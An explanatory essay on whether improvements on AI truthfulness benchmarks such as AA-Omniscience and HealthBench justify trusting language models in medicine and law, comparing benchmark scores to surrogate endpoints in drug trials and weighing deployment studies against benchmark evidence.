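# When gains on truthfulness benchmarks predict reliable AI in medicine and law

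## What truthfulness benchmarks measure and what a surrogate endpoint is

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers use to score how often a language model's statements are true or supported by a source. AI developers publish these scores when they release a new model, and people often cite a better score as a reason to trust the model with professional work. They infer that a model that makes fewer false statements on the test will also make fewer in a clinic or law office, and that patients and clients will come to less harm as a result. Both inferences need evidence beyond the score, which measures only performance on the test.

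A benchmark's own documentation can draw conclusions about a model's suitability from its score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that has health and law among its six subject areas. From the scores alone, the paper concluded that two models, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, would be unsuitable for applications that depend on factual accuracy. That is a reasonable warning about a bad score. But a hospital or law firm usually wants to know that a good score makes a model suitable, which is much harder to establish. That conclusion amounts to a safety claim, which is a public or contractual statement that a system is reliable enough for a stated use.

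Medicine has long faced the same problem with drugs. A drug may improve a laboratory measure within weeks, while the illness it is meant to prevent takes years to appear, so someone has to decide whether to act on the early measure. Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate endpoint and have developed ways to test whether it is reliable.

### From question to score

In the simplest kind of factuality benchmark, a model answers questions, a grader compares each answer with a reference, and the marks add up to a score. The grader is a person or, often in current benchmarks, another language model. An example question from Jackson and colleagues' test asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct because it lacks the requested precision, and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model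 replies that it is not certain without checking a source, the grader marks the reply as not attempted. Such a reply is an abstention, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

Benchmarks also differ in what the grader holds the answer against. The test company Artificial Analysis runs examples of the main kinds:

- Closed-book recall tests ask for facts and give the model no documents and no search tool, as in AA-Omniscience v1.1, the current version of the test above.
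- Faithfulness tests supply a document and check the answer against it, as in MLCR-AA, where a model answers 60 questions about long medical records and a panel of three AI judges decides by majority whether each answer is complete and free of contradictions with the record.
- Expert-rubric tests mark a free-form reply against criteria that professionals wrote, as in HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics by physicians.

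Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, but a language model, GPT-4.1, applies them. Some tests combine methods of grading. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, marks each piece of work against a rubric and also checks it against the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. A model may answer pharmacology questions correctly and still misstate part of a discharge summary. Similarly, a lawyer who uploads a contract has little use for a model's accuracy on case law if the model misquotes the contract.

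### Why the denominator matters

Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A answers everything and gets 60 right. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the remaining 35.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers ÷ all questions) | 60% | 55% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong answers ÷ everything not answered correctly | 100% | 22% |
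| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 20 | 45 |

Model A is ahead on accuracy and behind on every other row. A developer could truthfully advertise either model as the better one.

Which model a clinic should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, model A scores 60 − 40*k* and model B scores 55 − 10*k*, so B is better whenever *k* is larger than 1/6. A wrong drug dose surely does more than a sixth as much harm as a right one does good, so B is easily the better choice in that case. But valuing an abstention at 0 assumes that a clinician who gets no answer can find one elsewhere without difficulty, which may be false at night on a short-staffed ward.

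Real models also differ in this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's earlier models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, and o4-mini abstained on 1%. Most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, and OpenAI objects that, over thousands of questions, this makes a model that guesses look better than a careful one.

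A long answer to a medical question can easily contain seven or eight separate claims, and a tester may count either the false claims or the answers that contain at least one. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers models of the GPT-5 generation and slightly before, reports both. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses had one or more major incorrect claims. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so o3 did marginally better per claim and slightly worse per response. "Hallucination rate", the share of a model's outputs that are false or unsupported, could describe either count, so the term is close to useless without a stated denominator.

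### AA-Omniscience and the 4.2% figure

AA-Omniscience has perhaps the least intuitive denominator of all. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of false answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and admissions of ignorance.

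A model that abstains from every question has a perfect rate of zero. The rate can also rise when a model gives no more false answers than before. If the invented model B learned the answers to 25 of the 35 questions it had skipped and still made the same 10 mistakes, its rate would rise from 22% to 50% (10 of the 20 questions it still didn't answer correctly), even though it had become strictly more useful.

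For this reason the company publishes accuracy beside the rate, along with a net score, which is correct minus incorrect answers as a percentage of all questions. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has a weakness too. A model that never answers scores 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 in the first round of testing because only three models scored above zero.

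The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and fixed others that were ambiguous or wrong. These changes alone make most models score lower, so comparing a 2025 score with a 2026 one doesn't measure progress.

The table below shows how four leading models stood at the start of November 2026. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

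| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 22 |

Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, and Argon is the least likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Carbon has the highest net score when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. Fable and Argon tie on that score, even though Fable gives roughly ten times as many wrong answers. A hospital that looked only at the net score would miss this difference.

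Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 10 points from Google's Argon model to its newer Carbon model, while the hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) lists the higher rate among the new model's tradeoffs. A shrinking denominator doesn't explain the increase, since wrong answers per 100 questions also went up. Someone could cite the net score to argue that Carbon is the more truthful model, or the hallucination rate from the same run to argue that it isn't.

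A different hallucination rate for Carbon, 4.2%, circulated in November. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes it to the November 7 update of AA-Omniscience, but Artificial Analysis itself gave Carbon a rate of 11%. The 4.2% figure is probably Argon's. Voss describes it as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, which fits Argon's 48% accuracy and 4% hallucination rate.

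Whichever model it belongs to, 4.2% does not mean that the model is wrong 4.2% of the time. For Argon it would work out like this. Of 3,000 questions Argon answers about 1,440 correctly and fails to answer about 1,560 correctly. Among those 1,560 it gives a false answer to some 65, and to the other 1,500 or so it gives a partial answer or none. (By coincidence, Carbon's false answers come to between 4% and 5% of all the questions, so the loose reading lands near a true statement about Carbon by accident.)

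The figure is still useful because it shows that, on hard questions with short answers, Argon nearly always refrains from responding when it lacks the answer. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each state something false in 50% of such cases.

It is unclear how far this applies in a clinic. Each question has one exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number, and the model works without search. In the original test, the model was also told that abstaining was better than being wrong. A physician's question about a patient with four conditions has no single exact answer and comes without that instruction, and the physician may well be using a product that searches the literature first. The headline rate also pools health and law with software engineering and business. Jackson and colleagues caution against assuming that their grouping of models into more and less reliable ones holds for other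 scenarios or for questions of different difficulty.

### Surrogate and true endpoints

A true endpoint is the outcome that matters in practice, such as a patient's recovery. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use instead because it is faster or cheaper to observe.

Blood pressure is the textbook example of a successful surrogate endpoint. Few people in a trial will have a stroke in any one year, so a trial that counts strokes needs thousands of patients and years of follow-up, whereas a cuff measures blood pressure in a minute. Doctors knew early on that people with high blood pressure have more strokes, but high pressure might only accompany the real cause, in which case lowering it would not prevent strokes. Researchers tested this in randomized trials, and patients given a drug that lowers blood pressure had fewer strokes than those given a placebo. Drugs that lower pressure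 by quite different mechanisms also reduced strokes, so a side benefit of one particular drug is an unlikely explanation. Regulators now approve new blood pressure drugs based on their effect on blood pressure. Other surrogates have been less reliable, and some drugs improved the laboratory measure while harming patients.

The terms carry over to AI as follows.

| In a drug trial | In AI |
|---|---|
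| Treatment: a new drug | Model change: a new model, a new prompt or added document search |
| Control: a placebo or an older drug | The earlier system, or the professional working without one |
| Surrogate endpoint: blood pressure | The score on a factuality benchmark |
| True endpoint: stroke | The result in use, for a patient, a client or a court |

The analogy between benchmark scores and surrogate endpoints is imperfect in at least one way. In a blood pressure trial, researchers measure each patient's blood pressure and later record whether that same patient has a stroke. Benchmark questions don't come from patients or clients, so no case outcome is attached to the model's score. Researchers can relate scores to outcomes only by comparing how different model changes affect both, or by going back to grade the answers the model gave in real cases.

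Relying on the surrogate is also more tempting with AI than with drugs, because AI models change faster. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, but Google announced Carbon 15 days after it opened Argon to the wider public. A study of patient outcomes that began with Argon's release would have enrolled hardly any patients by then.

Candidates for the true endpoint in medicine include deaths, complications and recovery, and outcomes closer to the model's own work, such as whether the patient got the right diagnosis, the right dose or a timely referral. In law they include false citations in court filings, sanctions against lawyers, missed deadlines, and claims that a client lost through bad advice. Some of these outcomes are partly surrogates themselves. A correct diagnosis helps only if treatment follows, and a brief with no invented cases can still lose an argument that a better-informed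 lawyer would have won. Some are also easier to observe than others. A clerk can check a citation against a legal database in minutes, while the harm from poor advice on a lease may surface years later or never.

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what a benchmark gain proves. Some consider the gain evidence of reliability in itself, because they expect a model that states fewer falsehoods on a test to generally state fewer elsewhere. Others think only studies of outcomes in actual use can support a safety claim, however good the score. A third group would accept the score as a substitute for those outcomes, but only after researchers have validated it for that purpose, using criteria like those the statistician Ross Prentice set out for clinical trials in 1989.

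## The case for treating benchmark gains as evidence of reliability

The main proponents of this view are the companies that build language models, though they seldom argue for it at length. They state it in their release posts, usually within a sentence or two of a score. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which introduced a new default model for ChatGPT in May, is typical: "Instant is now more dependable, with significant improvements in factuality across the board". The main supporting figure came from an internal test on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance, in which the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant.

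Other posts also move from benchmark gains to claims about reliability, some more cautiously than others. When OpenAI (2026) launched its products for hospitals in January, it promised "better, more reliable care" and cited HealthBench scores, along with a study in working clinics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, moves from benchmark results to describing a model "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is more modest, following a table of improved HealthBench scores with "We hope this translates to wider access to trustworthy health intelligence for all users."

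The August document also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. If those prompts resemble the ones from May, the two reductions compound, and the August model makes about a fifth as many errors as the default model did in March (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19). A sceptic would then have to explain why such a large drop in false statements would not help patients and clients. A law firm has reason for caution, though, because these figures pool the three fields and the gain in law alone could be much smaller.

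### A false statement is the same failure anywhere

If a model wrongly states that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the sentence is equally false in a test and in a clinic. Fewer such sentences should therefore mean less harm, unless something offsets the gain. The reasoning is easier to check as a formula:

$$\text{harm} = e \times s \times d$$

Here *e* is the number of false statements per 1,000 answers, *s* is the share of them that someone acts on, and *d* is the average damage when they do. A benchmark gain is evidence about *e*. If *s* and *d* stay the same, cutting *e* by 52.5% cuts harm by 52.5%.

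For harm to rise instead, *s* × *d* would have to more than double, which is a lot but possible. For example, if the old model makes 40 false statements per 1,000 answers and clinicians catch 80% of them, 8 get through. If the new model makes 19, but clinicians have come to trust it and catch only half, 9 or 10 get through. These numbers are invented, but a factuality score can't rule them out because it doesn't measure *s*. It also doesn't show whether the remaining errors are the dangerous ones.

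The formula also doesn't count omissions. A reply about chest pain can contain no false statements and still leave out that the patient needs to go to hospital. HealthBench's rubrics penalize some such omissions, but a hallucination rate doesn't measure them.

Still, someone who knows only that a model's errors have halved should expect it to do less harm. They would need a specific reason, such as careless checking of its answers, to expect more harm.

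### Whether the scores rise together

A gain on one test would be stronger evidence of reliability if it reflected a general tendency to be truthful, and some results suggest that it does. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's test results, shows Claude Mythos Preview leading on three tests. It answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, and 60.1% on 100Q-Hard, where Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. But these figures all count correct answers to factual questions, so a model that knows more will lead on each of them.

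*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared two more distinct abilities across 14 models. One was writing accurate descriptions of Chinese entities, scored with FactScore, which measures how many of a text's individual claims are true. The other was finding the false passages in a text, scored by how closely the model's markings matched the real errors. The Pearson correlation between the two scores was 0.832, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' rankings, was 0.741. Squaring the Pearson correlation shows that a linear relationship with one score accounts for about 69% of the variation in the other.

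That correlation is strong, but it comes from comparing different models. A hospital deciding on an upgrade needs to know what happens when a developer changes a model. The researchers suspect the scores are correlated because both tasks draw on the model's memory of facts. If so, a developer who improves that memory will probably raise both scores, but raising one score in some other way may not raise the other. More frequent abstention, for example, lowers a hallucination rate without adding knowledge.

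Measures of truthfulness can rank models in opposite orders. Among the four leading models on AA-Omniscience, the more accurate a model was, the higher its hallucination rate.

Successive versions of one company's model are a better test because they show changes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety and performance report that accompanies a release) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give scores on several variants of HealthBench. HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' uses, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria on which several physicians agreed. The table shows the change in points from each version to the next, after OpenAI's adjustment for answer length.

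| Model change | Professional | HealthBench | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −6.6 | −6.8 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | +6.3 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | +2.2 | −2.8 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +3.7 | +2.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | +8.7 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | +4.2 | +1.3 | 0.0 |

Scores on HealthBench Professional and the original HealthBench moved in the same direction in five of six cases, which supports the view. Professional and Consensus scores did so in only two, although Consensus scores are already around 95 out of 100 and have little room to rise. Across all nine models with published scores, including two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, the correlation between Professional and HealthBench is about 0.7. Without GPT-5.1, it drops to about 0.4. GPT-5.1 wrote very long answers, and its HealthBench score fell only because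 of the length adjustment. Before the adjustment, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.

These are related tests from one company, so scores on unrelated tests may well track each other less closely. OpenAI's own factuality results are consistent with this. The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol brought the table's largest gain on Professional, but only "slightly fewer" factual errors in conversations that users had flagged. The next step brought half that gain on Professional but "substantially fewer" errors.

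OpenAI's staff found that improvements on HealthBench Professional were "much more predictive" of improvements on other held-out tests than improvements on older HealthBench variants were. This finding is relevant because it concerns gains, but it comes without a number, and it links those gains to results on other tests, not to reliability in practice.

### Errors in real conversations

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by grading what its models tell actual users. On ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found a major factual error in 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's. AIgazine, summarizing a later system card, gives 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use.

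GPT-5 Thinking appears in both sets of results. Its share of incorrect claims was 4.5% in the first and 1.1% in the second, but its share of responses with a major error was higher in the second. The prompts or the grading must have differed, so models can be safely compared only within a single set.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports the newest figure from live traffic: the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue fell by 71% in two months. Automated monitors flagged the issues in a stream of billions of health messages a week. This is the best evidence for the view because it comes from questions people really asked. But OpenAI describes the flags as possible issues and gives no starting rate. If the monitors still flag one response in 1,000, that is a million flagged responses per billion. The questions people asked may also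 have changed over the two months.

The test behind the 60% reduction from August is further from ordinary use. OpenAI chose prompts that models were likely to get wrong, and a language model with web access checked the claims in each response. OpenAI says the error rates don't reflect how common errors are in production.

A further problem is that one of the three prompt sets behind that figure consists of conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. A new model that errs just as often, but on different questions, would look better than the old one on this set. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, when OpenAI found that it repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. The size of the gain also depends on whether claims or responses are counted. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.5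 on flagged conversations, individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but responses contained an error only 3% less often, because the newer model made more claims per response.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested two ways to predict changes in how often OpenAI's models produce disallowed content, such as sexual material, after release. In the 13 cases where the rate in real use changed by at least half, prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted the direction of the change 7 times, about the same as chance. Having the new model write the next reply in recent real conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times. Factual errors may behave differently from disallowed content, but the result is a good reason to prefer figures from ordinary traffic over figures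 from difficult prompts.

Outsiders can rarely check either kind. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that the most informative evidence often relies on data that only the labs that built the models have. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, this left little independent evidence on whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, gave safe advice, even though about 40 million people a day were using it within weeks of its release.

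Even perfect grading would cover only what the model wrote. OpenAI also had physicians compare GPT-5.5 Instant's answers with answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access, and the reviewing physicians rated the model's answers higher. That is impressive, but neither they nor the monitors recorded whether a patient later went to hospital or took the right dose.

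### The cost of waiting

Defenders of benchmark evidence can accept all of this but object that the alternative is too slow. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports on a study of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics. The assistant used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the results came out in July 2025. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored twice as high on HealthBench. Models have since been replaced even faster. GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default for only three months, from May 5 to August 6, 2026.

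Delaying adoption also harms patients. OpenAI estimates that the assistant would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at that clinic network alone, or about 2,400 a month. These numbers make it understandable that the company complained in January 2026 that healthcare organizations "aren't adopting AI fast enough".

But the 29,000 comes from a study of the assistant in use. Nobody could have derived it from GPT-4o's benchmark scores, so the best available estimate of the harm from waiting depends on the kind of research the argument treats as too slow. A sentence in the Kenyan report also fits poorly with the whole view: "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor." If that is right, a hospital should expect fairly little from the next benchmark gain and more from better training and a better fit with clinicians' work.

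The decision itself comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that a new system does more good than harm, *B* the monthly benefit if it does, and *H* the monthly harm if it doesn't. Adopting it now is better than waiting when

$$pB > (1-p)H$$

If the possible harm and benefit are equal, *p* only needs to exceed one half. If the harm is five times as large, *p* must exceed five sixths. A better factuality score should raise *p*, and the increase may well be enough for low-stakes uses, such as drafting a letter that a clinician will read anyway. A hospital can also switch off software faster than a patient can recover from a bad drug, which lowers the possible harm, *H*, provided that someone is monitoring closely enough to notice it.

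### When the scored event is the harm

Proponents of this view have to concede that a score does not measure how people use the answers, and that a result from one set of questions may not carry over to another. These concessions do little to weaken their case when the test counts the same errors that users need to avoid. A court filing that cites a nonexistent case has already gone wrong when it reaches the judge. Suppose a firm has a system draft the kind of filings it normally produces, using the same search tools its lawyers use, and checks every citation against a legal database. The number of invented cases is then very close to a direct measure of the harm the firm wants to prevent. The same is true of the number of errors in summaries of patients' records that go into the file without anyone rereading them.

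Few published scores are of this kind. AA-Omniscience tests isolated facts, and OpenAI's high-stakes prompts mix three fields. Harvey LAB-AA comes closer with its rule against material hallucinations, but its tasks are a sample chosen by someone outside the firm. The firm would have to keep its own test from the developer so that nobody could tune the model to it.

The firm's sample of citations would also have to be large. If the firm checks 300 citations and finds none invented, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. For a firm that files 10,000 citations a year, a 1% rate would mean 100 invented citations a year, minus any its lawyers catch.

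## The case for accepting only studies of deployed outcomes

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers should use benchmark scores to find promising systems, but never to justify putting one into a clinic. They think that decision requires prospective studies, which follow a system in use and record what happens. Drug researchers treat laboratory results in a similar way. A compound that kills cancer cells in a dish may go on to a trial, but nobody prescribes it on that basis.

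Those who accept only studies of deployed outcomes argue that benchmark scores don't reliably predict clinical results. Some models with top scores have failed at clinical tasks that seem closely related to the benchmarks, while others with modest scores have brought real benefits.

Tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have had mixed results in hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model did well in internal validation and came into wide use, but it missed 67% of sepsis cases and wrongly raised an alert for 18% of patients, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026). Its second version was better at telling patients with sepsis from those without, yet *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* reports that few of its many alerts were correct. *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice* describes a randomized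 trial of a different tool in San Francisco, in which the hospital death rate fell from 21.3% to 8.96%. That result calls for caution because the fall is so large and the trial covered only two intensive care units.

These tools produce risk scores, not text. A closer example is the AI assistant in the Kenyan clinics, which proved useful even though a newer model had far outscored the model it used.

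*Position* has circulated with two abstracts. One says that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness", while the other makes the stronger claim that they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. Examples like these support the weaker claim, since they show that scores are sometimes misleading. The stronger claim needs an argument about what a benchmark can measure.

Reiter (2026), in *AI for Healthcare*, similarly argues that benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches but can't identify good ones. Reiter's main example is software that drafts doctors' notes. In 2022, a tool built on an early language model cut the time doctors spent writing reports by 9%. In a 2025 study, the best tool cut it by 9.5%, although the underlying models had improved enormously. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but Reiter plausibly argues that fewer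 mistakes don't save doctors much time as long as they have to check every line.

### A guide for developers and a certificate for buyers

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo thinks people who argue about benchmarks often have different uses in mind. A developer uses a benchmark as a compass, to see whether the latest change was an improvement. A buyer or regulator wants a certificate that the system is good enough. A compass only has to rank models correctly, but a certificate needs a score whose absolute level means something.

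A benchmark can rank models correctly but misstate their accuracy. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but their ranking barely changed.

If a hospital misreads a benchmark score, the harm falls on patients who had no part in the decision, whereas a developer who misreads one loses a training cycle.

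A hospital choosing between its current model and the successor needs to know which is better for its patients. The ImageNet result shows only that a ranking can carry over from one test to another test of the same task, so the models' ranking on a benchmark isn't enough to settle the choice.

### What conversations can and can't show

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that anyone who uses a score to predict results in practice assumes that the test resembles practice. They divide such assumptions into two kinds, according to the data needed to check them.

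| Assumption | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Real users write queries like those in the test | Task | Compare a sample of real queries with the test's |
| Users ask once, as in the test | Task | Measure performance on single questions and on longer exchanges |
| The model's answer is the final decision | Outcome | Observe what users decide after reading it |
| The measured result tracks the one that matters | Outcome | Find earlier evidence that links them, or run a trial |

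Task assumptions concern the conversations themselves. An assumption is of this kind if researchers can check it with a statistical test of whether prompts and responses have the same distribution in the benchmark as in deployment. When a task assumption fails, designers can fix the benchmark, for example by adding messages that patients wrote.

Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the model has answered. The group's summary for general readers, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), gives the example of a model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis in a patient who dismisses the advice. The legal equivalent is an associate who pastes a model's citation into a brief without reading the case. A benchmark contains only prompts and responses, so it can't record what the patient or the associate did, and adding more or better questions wouldn't change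 this.

People's opinions of a system can also be misleading. In a study by Abaluck and colleagues, cited by Raman and colleagues, health workers preferred the notes they had written with a model's help, but they were no better with that help at choosing which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

The paper writes the gap between benchmark and deployment as a sum with one term for each assumption *a*:

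$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Here $R_B(f)$ is the loss of model *f* on the benchmark, such as its error rate, $R_D(f)$ is its loss in deployment, and $\Gamma_a$ is the part of the difference due to assumption *a*. To estimate a term, researchers relax one assumption, measure again and note the change. The result depends on the order in which they do this. Suppose a model had these error rates:

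| | Single message | Longer exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Physician writes | 10% | 15% |
| Patient writes | 20% | 40% |

The gap is 30 points. If researchers switch first to patients' messages and then to longer exchanges, they attribute 10 points to the writer and 20 to the length. If they switch in the opposite order, they attribute 25 to the writer and 5 to the length. The split depends on the order because the two problems make each other worse. For example, a patient who leaves out a symptom at the start may misdirect the whole exchange.

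For this reason, Raman and colleagues use the sum only to rank assumptions, and they give the most weight to a term that is large in several orderings. They applied this method to a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues and found that outcome assumptions made up about half the gap.

### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues propose that designers publish a BenchmarkCard with each benchmark, a short form that states who wrote the questions, what information they contain and what the score measures. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) likewise asks designers to document a benchmark's assumptions and likely failures. A hospital then adds a column on whether each answer holds for its own planned use. For AA-Omniscience and a physician with a question about a patient, part of the card might look like this:

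| Question on the card | AA-Omniscience | Does it hold for the physician? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the questions contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Often not |
| Is there one message or several? | One | Often several |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Yes | No, the physician decides |
| What does the score measure? | Agreement with a reference answer | No, the patient's recovery matters |

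The card is only the start of what the paper calls staged evaluation:

1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect real conversations to check the task assumptions.
3. Test those assumptions, and improve the model wherever performance drops sharply.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance and look for existing evidence on each.
5. Run behavioural studies or randomized trials on the important ones that lack evidence.

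The later stages can be fairly easy to check. If patients nearly always follow the model's advice, the quality of the advice is a good enough measure. A hospital can also make such an assumption true, for instance by sending patients reminders to follow the advice, but this is only a good idea if the advice is right.

Raman and colleagues say that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples from the place of use, which seems optimistic. If one message in ten left out an important symptom in the benchmark and one in five did in the clinic, comparing 50 messages from each would detect the difference only about three times in ten. A small test that finds no problem is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Raman and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has validated the cards.

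### Proxies, snapshots and averages

Mondal and Bhardwaj reach a similar position from 28 cases they collected in education, healthcare, software and law. They found three recurring failures.

The most familiar problem is called proxy displacement, in which people treat a convenient measure as if it were the thing they care about. One healthcare algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, so the programme it selected patients for enrolled too few Black patients. In law, people have mistaken fluent answers that cited invalid authorities for sound ones.

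Temporal collapse means mistaking performance at one moment for a lasting ability. Students who complete a task with a chatbot may be unable to do it alone a month later. A clinician who relies on an AI assistant for years could likewise get worse at spotting its errors, and a test of the model would not reveal this decline.

The third failure, distributional concealment, occurs when a good average hides bad results for some groups. A system with a 3% error rate might be wrong for 22% of patients in a minority that makes up 5% of the total, and for 2% of all other patients.

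Mondal and Bhardwaj set out to document failures, so their collection can't show how often good scores and good results occur together. Several of the cases don't involve language models, including the Epic model and COMPAS, a tool used in criminal sentencing.

Their advice for law also fits awkwardly with their general position. They want courts and bar associations to require independent audits of hallucinations and citations, with separate results for each jurisdiction, role and type of query. Such audits are sensible, but they count errors in a system's output, just as benchmarks do. Where a false citation is itself the harm, supporters and critics of benchmarks can recommend nearly the same test.

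### A new trial for every update

Taken strictly, this view requires a new trial whenever a model changes. Regulators don't require one for every change in how a drug is made. A company that moves production to another factory can usually show through laboratory comparisons that the product is equivalent, and it needs new clinical trials only if the comparisons leave serious doubt.

The demand would also be impossible to meet at the current pace. A randomized trial typically takes at least a year (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*). GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default for far less time than that. Few systems have had even one trial. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine, of which 19 were prospective randomized trials.

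Still, a model update is a bigger change than moving a drug's production to a new factory. A tablet from the new factory contains the same molecule, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are different models, more like two drugs of the same class, and regulators ask for trials of the second drug. Rewording a prompt is perhaps closer to a change of factory, although even rewording can change a model's answers considerably.

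Many people who want evidence from deployment ask for less than a new trial. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), which evaluates a system that matches patients to trials, limits its results to the versions tested. The paper calls for local revalidation before clinical use after a substantive change to the model, prompts or document search. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for respiratory care, recommends repeating validation after updates and starting prospective tests in silent or simulated workflows.

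In a silent test, also called a shadow deployment, the system runs alongside normal work and staff record its answers without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses. It also recommends limited rollouts, with stopping rules set in advance, for systems that directly influence what users do. A shadow deployment protects patients and is good for checking assumptions about the task, but it can't test whether people would act well on the answers. A hospital that approves an update this way assumes that its staff will respond to the new model as they did to the old one.

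*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes a more ambitious trial of the whole system, including its users, interface and update process. Developers could replace the underlying model during the trial while researchers continuously monitored the results. For more than 30 years, researchers running some early-stage drug trials have similarly used incoming results to adjust how they assign patients.

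This would solve much of the timing problem, but the overall result could hide a bad update. Suppose a year-long trial covers four versions for three months each. If the first three cut treatment errors by 10% and the last raises them by 10%, the average is a 5% reduction, but the hospital is left with the harmful version. Monitoring might catch this if enough patients had used the last version. Rosenthal and colleagues also accept that continual change may be too risky for some uses, such as surgical robots.

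The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes they intend to make and how they will check them. Makers then don't need a new review for each planned change, but somebody still has to decide which checks are good enough.

### One hospital's result

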